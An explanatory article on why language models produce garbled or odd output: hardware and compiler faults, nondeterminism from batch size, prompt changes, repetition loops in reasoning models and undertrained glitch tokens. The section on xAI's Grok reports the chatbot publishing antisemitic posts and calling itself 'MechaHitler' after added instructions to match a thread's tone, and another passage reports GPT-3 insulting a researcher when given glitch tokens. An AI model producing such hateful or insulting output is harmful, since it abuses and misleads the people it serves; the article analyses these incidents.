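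Losing the top token does the most damage when the model is most certain. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, the sampler picks the second or third, which may still be reasonable. If the top token has a probability of 0.999, all the alternatives share the remaining 0.001, and the result will probably look absurd.

Comparisons between set-ups that share the same weights indicate that the weights did not cause these faults. The Thai greetings did not appear on the other companies' platforms that offer Claude, and they stopped when Anthropic reversed its change. For the compiler bug, engineers wrote a short program that triggered the fault on TPUs but gave correct results on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Anthropic confirmed this bug only for the model Haiku 3.5. It suspected the same cause behind complaints about Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests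 but could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, so the diagnosis is less certain for that model.

The compiler bug could also make a prompt fail on one request but not the next, and its behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. To users, the model seemed to have become unreliable.

### Faults on busy servers

Developers have continued to find similar faults. Zhipu AI's *Scaling Pain* (2026) reports that the company's GLM-5 models sometimes produced garbled text, repetitions and rare characters when they worked as coding agents. Engineers could not reproduce the problem in a standard set-up, but it returned at a rate of three to five in 10,000 when they imitated the live service and raised the load. The dependence on load is better evidence that the weights were not the cause than the first failure to reproduce the problem, since a standard test may also use shorter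 or simpler contexts than a real coding task. LMSYS Org's *SGLang v0.5.12.post1 is live* (2026), which announces an update to the serving software SGLang, lists a fix for garbled text from the model DeepSeek V4-Pro on two types of GPU, a fault that resembles the ChatGPT case.

Some incidents remain unexplained. In August 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok sent users gibberish, mainly on a web version called Grok Lite, according to OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026). Gizmodo reported that TechCrunch journalists could not replicate the problem and that Grok's official account blamed a "rare temporary generation glitch". A chatbot's own explanation is not evidence about its servers. A problem that appears suddenly and soon goes away may well be an execution fault, but a bad decoding setting or a changed instruction would look much the same.

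### Different answers at temperature 0

Even without a bug, a model can answer the same prompt differently at temperature 0, where the software always takes the likeliest token. The reason lies in how computers store numbers. Floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits and an exponent. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250, because the exact sum of 1,253.4 needs five. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions matters:

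$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first calculation, 0.1 is lost to rounding because it is too small to change the much larger number. These examples come from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. The company also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum was zero, but the computer gave 102 different results, all within about $10^{-16}$ of zero.

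Thinking Machines found that the variation in language models' answers does not come from the order in which a GPU's processor cores finish their work. The calculations that produce a model's output do not normally depend on that order, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. Many engineers had assumed that answers vary because a GPU works on many parts of a sum at once and adds the parts in whatever order they finish.

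The variation comes mainly from changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Each core can add up a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine their partial results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server at the time.

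To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, after the physicist's date of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Thinking Machines then replaced the kernels with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 outputs were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with an improved version of this method and 26 seconds with the usual software.

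The number 80 comes from one prompt and one model, so it is not a general rate. It would also be odd to call any of these texts faulty, since each order of addition is legitimate and Queens is part of New York City. Small rounding differences can change the choice only where the model has learned to give two tokens almost equal probability. They are therefore a poor explanation for word salad, which requires very unlikely tokens to be chosen repeatedly. Deliberate sampling at higher temperatures is a separate and usually much larger source of variation.

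### After a corrupted token

A fault that lasts for a single token can still affect everything after it. Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ is writing an answer, and a fault puts the wrong token $x'_t$ at position $t$. If the software works correctly from then on, the next token comes from these probabilities:

$$p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, x'_t)$$

When a fault causes only one wrong token, the model still computes the correct probabilities for the context that includes it, so the learned function and the decoding rule explain the continuation. An engineer can check this by running the model on the text, up to and including the wrong token, with software that is known to work. If similar continuations appear, they are the model's learned response to a strange context.

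If a fault inserts a Thai greeting into English text, for example, the model might return to English or continue in Thai. Either would be a learned response, although training may have included so few similar texts that nobody could predict which. Anthropic says its tests missed the bugs of 2025 partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes." This is an observation by engineers, not a measured rate, but it suggests that Claude's learned responses to corrupted text are often sensible.

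ChatGPT's repeated "Happy listening!" is harder to classify. The kernels may have kept giving wrong results and produced every repetition, or they may have scrambled only the earlier text, in which case the loop may have been the model's learned response to nonsense. OpenAI's account does not show which happened.

The argument also depends on the fault showing up in the text. Servers store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and a fault can damage these stored numbers while the text stays intact. In *One token to corrupt them all*, the engineer Gardin describes a case at AI21 Labs in which the model Jamba Reasoning 3B wrote gibberish with high confidence. The serving program vLLM had misclassified some new requests when memory was limited, which corrupted the model's stored state. The model was then working from numbers that probably no text would have produced,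 so it makes little sense to call the gibberish a learned response to its context or to treat the high confidence as a sign that the model had learned to write it.

The AI21 gibberish appeared during reinforcement learning, a stage at which errors in running a model can become part of what it learns. Thinking Machines showed a related problem in a training run on mathematics questions. The software that generated the answers rounded numbers differently from the software that computed the weight updates. When the engineers left the mismatch uncorrected, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when they applied a statistical correction or made the two calculations match bit for bit. The weights from a collapsed run would presumably give bad answers even on perfect hardware, and those answers would reflect what the model had learned.

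### Correct runs on changed inputs

Sometimes a software bug changes what the model receives, and the weights then run correctly on the wrong input. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. Users found the agent less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
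- On 26 March, it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated it on every later turn. The agent lost the record of why it had taken earlier steps, and it became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a drop of 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

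InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights did not change. Anthropic reported that the software that runs the models was also unaffected, but it did not describe how it checked or say how many users were affected. So none of the three changes caused an execution fault, though one was a bug. When an agent repeats itself because its notes are missing, its weights are producing their normal response to a context without those notes.

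xAI gave a similar explanation for a much more serious incident. On 8 July 2025, Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, published antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added outdated instructions to the system, and they stayed active for 16 hours. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

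xAI said it had identified the responsible lines through ablations, experiments that remove parts of the input and observe what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some cases and to reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread.

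Journalists had first suspected a different instruction. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to a weekend update that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on 8 July, but it is not among the three lines the company later blamed. The company's statement gives no figures from the ablations, so outsiders cannot judge how well those tests distinguished between the candidate instructions.

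If the ablations were sound, they show that the instructions made a difference, but not that the cause was independent of the model. None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews. An instruction to match the tone of a post leads to praise of Hitler only if the model has learned to imitate extremist writing and the instruction outweighs whatever training it had against hate speech. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that the training, the instructions and the material Grok drew on had probably all contributed. Even Elon Musk, who owns xAI, described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a learned tendency.

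xAI does have a partial defence. Most models that follow instructions will produce offensive text if the instructions demand it strongly enough, and the result then reveals little about any one model. But the three lines are mild by that standard. A fairer test would give the same lines and the same threads to several other models. If most of them wrote similar posts, the instructions would explain most of the incident, whereas if only Grok did, the explanation would have to include its training.

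xAI deleted the outdated code and promised to publish the new instructions, which should keep those three lines from reaching Grok. Neither step changes the model's weights, so a future instruction with a similar effect, or a user who sets a similar tone, could bring the behaviour back.

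## Repetition loops and the choice of the next word

A language model can repeat the same sentence until it reaches its output limit, even when the hardware is working properly. The weights determine the probability of each possible next word, and the decoding rule uses those probabilities to choose one, so either could cause the repetition. Researchers can separate their effects by changing one while holding the other fixed.

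### Likely words and unlikely texts

Researchers first suspected the decoding rule. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman and colleagues studied methods that search for the most probable text, such as beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends the ones with the best scores. These methods produced text that was bland, incoherent or stuck in loops. This was surprising because training rewards a model for giving real text a high probability. But people regularly use words that a model rates as fairly unlikely.

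The most likely text can also be strange, as a biased coin shows. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Yet the probability of that sequence is only about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$, and a typical sequence has about 40 tails. Greedy decoding from a perfect model of this coin would write "heads" forever. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, now usually called top-p, as a remedy.

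### Repetition that feeds on itself

A language model computes every probability from the text so far, unlike the coin, whose tosses don't depend on earlier ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a model with 750 million weights on Wikipedia articles, where only 0.02% of sentences repeat the previous one. With greedy decoding, the model still wrote over and over that a lunar crater was on the southern edge of the northern highlands.

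To find out why, they copied a sentence up to 100 times, gave the copies to the model and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. In the first repeat, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the original sentence. The probabilities then rose almost without interruption until they levelled off. They rose faster for sentences that were likely to begin with, which is a problem for greedy decoding because it produces such sentences.

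The effect also appeared with strings of random words, which makes it a little more plausible that ChatGPT's repeated "Happy listening!" was a learned response to scrambled text. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports the same effect in a newer test, on a model from which developers had removed weights to save memory. The probabilities of a repeated sentence about a peaceful cemetery quickly approached their maximum.

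It is less obvious why training on text with so few repeated sentences should produce this tendency. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words earlier. This often gives the right word, because long documents repeat names and set phrases. A few unusual documents may add to the effect. If a line has already appeared fifty times on a web page, it will probably appear again, so giving another repetition a high probability may be an accurate prediction of web text, even though the repetition is useless to someone who wants an answer.

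*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes a continuing disagreement among researchers over whether loops come from repetition in the training data or from copying mechanisms in the trained network. Evidence for the first explanation includes a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues sorted training text by how repetitive it was and found that models trained on more repetitive text repeated themselves more. The two explanations seem compatible, since the data shape the network. It is still unclear how much each matters across models that different developers trained in different ways.

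### Loops when the model runs out of facts

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, treat loops as one of several fallbacks for a model that lacks the knowledge to continue. Using greedy decoding, they asked models for 25 answers to questions with at most 15 correct answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. Among the Pythia models, which differ in size but share the same training data, the small ones mostly repeated earlier answers. The larger ones gave more correct answers but invented more false ones. When the questions were about fictional people, invented answers rose from about 15% of the total in models with under a billion weights to over 30% in larger ones.

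The same order appeared during training, when early versions of a model repeated themselves and later versions made up facts. Within a single answer the order was reversed, with correct facts first, then made-up ones, then repetition. Random sampling reduced the repetition but produced more false statements, which are harder for readers to notice than loops. So a decoding rule that removes loops from a factual list does not supply the missing facts.

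### Reasoning models and their teachers

Loops became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but returned with reasoning models, whose chains of thought contain a lot of restating and backtracking. In the fullest study, *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the problems from two years of AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

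All nine models looped at low temperature:

| Model | Looping answers at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Looping fell as temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings. Within a family, larger models looped less. (The number before "B" is the number of weights in billions.)

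The most telling comparison is between QwQ-32B and its students, the OpenThinker3 models, which were trained on text it wrote. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop about as often as the teacher. But with the same greedy rule, the smaller student looped in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 4%, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

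Harder problems also led to more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% of its answers to easy ones. The two Phi-4 models instead looped more on easier problems, apparently because they often reached the answer and then kept repeating a statement that they would now present it.

In one problem, twelve letters are paired at random into six alphabetised words, and the task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that a word is its two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had both OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher model continue it with greedy decoding. All five of OpenThinker3-1.5B's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did.

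They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for any of the insights needed to solve the problem. One of the student's continuations contained such an insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, 8 of the student's did and 32 of the teacher's. Raising the temperature helped the student somewhat, but changing the weights helped far more. The test covered only one problem, and the judge was another language model.

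Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, disagree with Pipis and colleagues about the effect of model size. They built a set of 700 problems that provoke loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes, and found no significant link between looping and either model size or training on a teacher's text. But their results for size varied by model family. The DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models looped on 62%, 56% and 50% of the problems as size rose from 7 to 32 billion weights, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues, while the Qwen3 reasoning models stayed near 30% at every size. Size probably matters where it limits what a model can learn from its particular training data.

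### Hard steps and easy restatements

Pipis and colleagues explain how an error in learning can turn into a loop with a simple result, their Proposition 3.1. Suppose there are $n$ equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In the training text, the writer takes the correct step with probability $1-p$ and does something easy, such as restating the last line, with probability $p$. A learner that cannot tell the situations apart has to use the same probabilities $q$ in all of them. Training pushes it to maximise

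$$p \log q_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1-p}{n} \log q_i ,$$

where $q_0$ is the probability of the easy action and $q_i$ that of the $i$-th step. Under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, the maximum is at

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

The easy action keeps all of its probability, while the learner spreads the rest over every step that might be correct.

If $p = 0.4$ and $n = 6$, a learner that cannot tell the situations apart gives each of the six candidate steps a probability of 0.1 and restating the last line 0.4. Greedy decoding then restates the line forever, even though the learner gives moving on a total probability of 0.6. A learner that could tell the situations apart would give all of that 0.6 to the correct step, and greedy decoding would take it.

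At temperature 1, the chance of five restatements in a row is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. At temperature 0.5, each probability is squared and rescaled, so the probability of restating rises to $0.16/(0.16 + 6 \times 0.01)$, or about 0.73, and the chance of five in a row rises to about 20%.

Five of the six exits from the loop are wrong, so the model can leave it without finding the right step. If every wrong step eventually leads back to the same point, the model at temperature 1 takes ten attempts on average to pick the right one, while the better learner takes fewer than two.

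These figures assume that restating a line leaves the probabilities unchanged, but Xu and colleagues found otherwise. Suppose instead that each restatement doubles the odds of another (an invented rate). At temperature 1, the chance of restating then rises from 0.40 to 0.57, 0.73, 0.84 and 0.91, and the chance of five in a row rises from 1% to about 13%. About nine in ten of the runs that reach five would never leave the loop. At temperature 0.5, the chance of five in a row is about 64%. In a real model the probability levels off, so a sampled loop must eventually end, but if it levels off at 0.99, the loop lasts about 100 more restatements on average.

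### A maze with one hard turn

To test the explanation, Pipis and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial maze. A start point leads to a junction with five branches, and the goal is at the end of one. The labels are shuffled each time, so the network must work out the correct branch from a list of connections. In the training examples, a walker moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the junction is hard to learn. A network that cannot tell which branch is correct should split the 0.7 evenly, giving each branch about 0.14, which is less than the 0.3 for jumping back.

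With greedy decoding, the trained networks shuttled between the start and the junction. They reached the goal in 5.48% of mazes, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. When the branches were shorter and the choice was easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

In a variant whose training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, sampling at temperature 1 raised accuracy to about 72%. However, the model's walks were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's, and a perfect learner reached the goal almost every time. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

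Loops also appeared when nothing was hard to learn. In another version, the training walks picked a branch at random, followed it to the end and started again if the goal was not there. The network learned almost equal probabilities for the five branches, but the small errors persisted from one visit to the next. The same branch had the highest probability on 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding entered the most-visited branch about 12 times per maze and had an accuracy of 44%. All the positive temperatures tested raised accuracy to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were no longer than those in the training data. Temperature is therefore an adequate fix when the learned error is this small.

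In a third experiment relevant to self-reinforcement, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that only looped. This hardly changed the network's early choices, but once the network had begun to loop, its probability of jumping back rose towards 1. Without those examples, that probability stayed roughly constant. A tiny amount of repetitive training text may therefore be enough to teach a model to keep looping once it starts.

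All these figures come from a corrected version of the paper, because the original maze experiments contained a software error. Rerunning them changed some details but not the main conclusions. The larger uncertainty is whether real chains of thought work like the maze, since nobody can list every possible next step in a proof and measure its probability.

### What happens inside the network

For each token, a network's attention mechanism assigns weights to the tokens so far and uses those weights to combine their information. Duan and colleagues found that the weights concentrate on the beginning of the text and on the most recent tokens. Once the recent text is repetitive, most of the information reaching the next token comes from copies of the same sentence.

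They also found that a model entering a loop first goes back over the same ideas in different words, often starting sentences with "But" or "Wait", and only later repeats itself exactly. A detector that read the network's internal state predicted loops more than 40 sentences ahead on average. It caught between 64% and 76% of loops, depending on the model, with false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal texts. Such early detection is hard to reconcile with the idea that loops begin as an accident of word choice.

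The opposite failure has a more exact explanation. When users ask some models to repeat one word many times, the models stop repeating it and produce unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this to the attention sink, a tendency to give the first token in a text far more attention than the others. Sinks seem to help models write fluently by absorbing attention that isn't useful elsewhere.

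In Llama 2, the model Yona and colleagues studied most closely, the first attention layer marks the first token. A neuron in a later layer responds by adding very large values to that token's vector, and these values attract attention in the layers after it. When the researchers switched off such neurons, the large values shrank for both the first token and repeated tokens.

The first layer makes the mistake because a long run of one word resembles the start of a text. The first token has nothing but itself to attend to. A token after many copies of itself has almost nothing else either. If $k$ other tokens precede $n$ copies and all of them attract similar attention, the share left for the others is about

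$$\frac{k}{k+n}.$$

With 10 other tokens and 500 copies, that is 2%. Yona and colleagues prove that, as $n$ grows, the network's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of the same word alone. The network then treats each copy as if it were the first token, and its output becomes erratic. A small patch to the mechanism fixed the problem without harming the model's general performance.

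Few strange outputs have such a complete explanation. The failure recurs when the software runs correctly, and training produced the mechanism behind it, which also operates in ordinary text. The mechanism explains why a model breaks off a repetition it was asked for, but not why models start repetitions that nobody requested.

### The search for a loop circuit

Researchers have found parts of models that are involved in unwanted loops, but no single circuit for them. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes "repetition neurons". Some detect a repeating pattern, and others, nearer the output, promote copying. These neurons often amplify signals from induction heads, the attention components that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. In models that write protein sequences instead of language, *Controlling Repetition in Protein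 Language Models* (2026) found no such specialized neurons. Activity linked to repetition was spread over many neurons.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct attempt to remove loops from a language model. It studies Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop on long factual lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for every remaining entry. Reversing the effect of one neuron removed all 13 loops from the 128 test runs used to choose that neuron. On 96 new runs, it only reduced the loops from six to four, and three of those four were not among the original six.

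Slightly larger edits worked better. Across all four Gemma models, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 new runs. For one model, however, the chosen edits did no better than random edits of the same size, and the parts that seemed most important differed from one loop to the next. The results show that changing the weights can remove loops while the decoding rule stays the same, but not that Gemma has a loop circuit.

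With longer output limits, the two larger models often corrected themselves endlessly instead of repeating the same text exactly. One generated thousands of tokens while trying to name a television episode, and wrote "I am looping" along the way. Chatbots' spirals over a seahorse emoji look similar. Like the loops that Ivgi and colleagues studied, these failures are consistent with the model lacking a fact, and no edit that suppresses repetition can supply it.

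Lazaridis and colleagues also tested a common alternative, the repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A strong penalty spoiled 22 of 30 attempts to write a computer program, because code has to reuse commands. It also turned a stock refusal into "I cannot help with thus".

### Removing loops by training

If learned probabilities are part of the cause, further training should reduce loops even under greedy decoding. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) reports such a test. The company's engineers had a model generate loops and found the token that started the first repeat in each, often an ordinary word such as "the", "So" or "Wait". They then trained the model to prefer up to 20 plausible alternatives at that position, while keeping its other probabilities close to their old values. The share of looping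 answers under greedy decoding fell from 22.9% to 1% for Qwen3.5-4B, and from 10.2% to 1.4% for an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B.

After the training, both models also scored higher on tests and did best at temperatures near zero. Liquid AI suggests that higher temperatures had seemed good for reasoning mainly because they prevented loops. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two small models. *Jais 3* (2026) has since applied the same kind of training to six models with between 0.9 and 375 billion weights, so it evidently does not treat loops as a problem for small models only.

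Other kinds of training can also reduce looping. According to Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026), that model's looping rate fell from about 15% after supervised fine-tuning to 4.3% after training on preferred and rejected answers, and to 0.4% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning does not always help. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had a small amount of it, looped as often as Phi-4-reasoning. The effect seems to depend on what the training rewards. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B looped in 48.1% of answers after training with one score for the whole answer and in 26.5% after training with scores for individual steps. These figures include answers with many self-corrections, so they are not comparable with those above. For agents that repeat actions, *DeLoop* (2026) uses the looping action as the rejected example and the first later action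 that breaks the loop as the preferred one.

These results show that loops depend on the weights as well as the decoding rule. The same greedy rule produces many loops with one set of weights and hardly any with another. At the start of the loop in the worked example, the model gives repeating a 40% probability and moving on a total of 60%, yet greedy decoding always repeats. After enough repetitions, the learned function itself gives nearly all the probability to another one, and most decoding rules will then produce it.

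Training a model not to loop does not necessarily teach it the step it could not find. Lazaridis and colleagues repeated Liquid AI's procedure on Qwen3.5-4B and tested it on 400 prompts. The training removed the repetition from all 181 answers that had looped, but only 68 of them ended on their own. The other 113 still ran to the output limit.

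## Words and symbols the model was barely trained on

Developers set a language model's vocabulary before training and may build it from a different collection of text. As a result, some entries hardly ever appear in the training data. When one of these undertrained entries, which researchers call glitch tokens, appears in a prompt, the model may misread it, fail to repeat it or answer with an insult, even though the software works and the decoding rule is ordinary. This behaviour comes from the model's weights, but training did little to shape it. Training plays a much larger part in the equally odd answers that a model can give when asked for a seahorse emoji, which does not exist.

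### How vocabulary entries go unused

The usual way to build a vocabulary, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often. For example, "t" and "h" become "th", and later "th" and "e" become "the". The software stops when the vocabulary reaches the developers' chosen size. It selects pairs only by how often they occur, so a string that is very common in one small part of the internet can become an entry. " SolidGoldMagikarp", with its leading space, was the user name of a very active Reddit poster, and it became one of the 50,257 entries that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share.

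If the training text contains few of those posts, the entry rarely appears in training. The building process can also leave useless entries by itself. The software created the entry "GoldMagikarp" as a step towards " SolidGoldMagikarp", and the shorter entry had almost no use once the longer one existed. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, cites a study called LiteToken, which found that about 10% of the tokens in major tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) are such leftovers.

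The training formula shows what happens to an unused entry. Let $w_i$ be the output vector of token $i$ and $h$ the context's vector, so that their inner product is the token's logit. For one position in the text, the loss $L$ changes with $w_i$ as follows:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (p_i - \mathbf{1}_i)\,h$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave token $i$, and $\mathbf{1}_i$ is 1 if that token came next and 0 otherwise. Training moves each vector in the opposite direction. The vector of the token that came next moves towards $h$ in proportion to $1 - p_i$, and every other vector moves away from $h$ in proportion to its own $p_i$. At the start of training, all 50,257 tokens are about equally likely, so $p_i$ is roughly 0.00002 and the correct token's vector moves about 50,000 times as far as any other.

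A token that never comes next receives only the tiny pushes, which get smaller still as its probability falls. All unused tokens receive much the same pushes, so their vectors drift in a common direction and never acquire anything specific to the word. Many models keep a second vector for each token, which they use when the token appears in the input. Its gradient is zero unless the token occurs in the text, so for an unused token it stays close to the random numbers it started with. (Most developers use refinements of this procedure that rescale the steps or shrink all the weights slightly. Real vectors can therefore move further than the formula suggests, but they still carry almost no information about the word.)

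### From SolidGoldMagikarp to DeepSeek

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) brought the problem to wide attention in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They were sorting the vocabulary's vectors into clusters. Most clusters grouped words with related meanings, but the same odd strings kept appearing near the clusters' centres. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), explains that these were the tokens closest to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 vectors. One would expect to find vectors roughly there if training had not moved them towards any particular meaning.

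When the researchers put these tokens into prompts, GPT-3 models reliably insulted Watkins and could not repeat the tokens correctly. Many of the tokens also made the models give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0. One plausible explanation is that an uninformative vector often leaves the model with nearly tied choices for the next token, so rounding can change which one it picks. By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT appeared to have been fixed, but an older GPT-3 model that OpenAI still offered to developers continued to behave strangely.

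A commenter under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* pointed out that the Pythia models, which use a different tokenizer, did not seem to have such tokens in the same way. This is informal evidence that the cause is the vocabulary rather than something common to all language models.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, automated the search for these tokens. They examine the tokenizer, compute indicators from the model's weights and then test the suspicious tokens with prompts. These indicators work because unused tokens end up with similar vectors. Some tokens are certain to be unused, such as those that developers reserve for later, so a token whose vector resembles theirs is a good candidate for testing. The prompts are still necessary because a rare word can have an unusual vector and work well.

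Newer models have the same problem. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes an exploration of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which have a vocabulary of 128,000 entries. The models were told to repeat a given string and nothing else. When the string was " Nameeee", they sometimes took it for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression. To repeat a string, a model must recognise it in the input and give it a high probability in the output, so a failure alone does not show which step went wrong. But the substitutes suggest that the models did not recognise " Nameeee", because a model that recognised it but could not print it would presumably have produced something closer, such as "Name".

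### Finding suspect tokens without running the model

Miyashita looks for problem tokens by analysing only the output matrix, the table that holds one output vector for every token. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition rewrites this matrix $W$ as $USV^\top$. It finds a set of perpendicular axes for the vectors and orders them by how far the vectors extend along each. The score for token $v$ is

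$$\mathrm{WPS}(v) = \sum_k S_k\,|U_{vk}|.$$

Each product $S_k U_{vk}$ is the token's coordinate on one axis, so the score adds up the sizes of all its coordinates. In effect it measures how long the token's vector is. Miyashita treats tokens as candidates if their score is more than two standard deviations below the average:

| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 | 9,819 | 4.88% |
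| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 | 5,885 | 3.87% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 | 5,543 | 2.17% |

A token can score below the threshold without being a glitch token. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them would fall below it even if every token in the model worked, and Gemma's share is close to that. Gemma's lowest scorers were mostly single characters and control codes, which Miyashita regards as redundant entries. Miyashita also calls the threshold a heuristic and has not yet checked the method against lists of known glitch tokens.

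The tokens at the bottom of the other two lists look more like real cases. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the lowest scores belong to reserved slots that stand for no text. A dense group of Chinese phrases from gambling and lottery spam scores slightly higher, along with a phrase about a plant encyclopaedia that users had already reported as a glitch token. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a large group of tokens has an almost identical minimum score. The group includes Thai words, Hebrew sequences and "ForCanBeConvertedToF", a scrap of text from programming software. The shared score is consistent with unused vectors drifting in the same way.

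Later training may leave such vectors unchanged. Miyashita compared the base version of Gemma-2-2B with Google's instruction-tuned version and found that their output matrices were virtually identical in structure. In Qwen, the tuning rearranged some groups of tokens, so the effect varies between models.

The same analysis also found well-trained tokens. Some of Qwen's stronger groups contain words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print. Miyashita infers that these words were common enough in the training text to leave a clear trace, and they survived the tuning. If Qwen wrote one of them, the output would be unwelcome, but the model would have had plenty of opportunity to learn the word in training. Gemma's most coherent group consists of English words spelled as they were in books printed before the nineteenth century.

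### In the weights without being learned

A glitch token is likely to produce a strange response even when the model's weights are run correctly, so the failure belongs to the learned function. But "learned" should mean shaped by training, and the response to a glitch token fails that test only in part. The model misreads " Nameeee" because the token's input vector is still mostly random, and no training text taught it that the word resembles an emoji.

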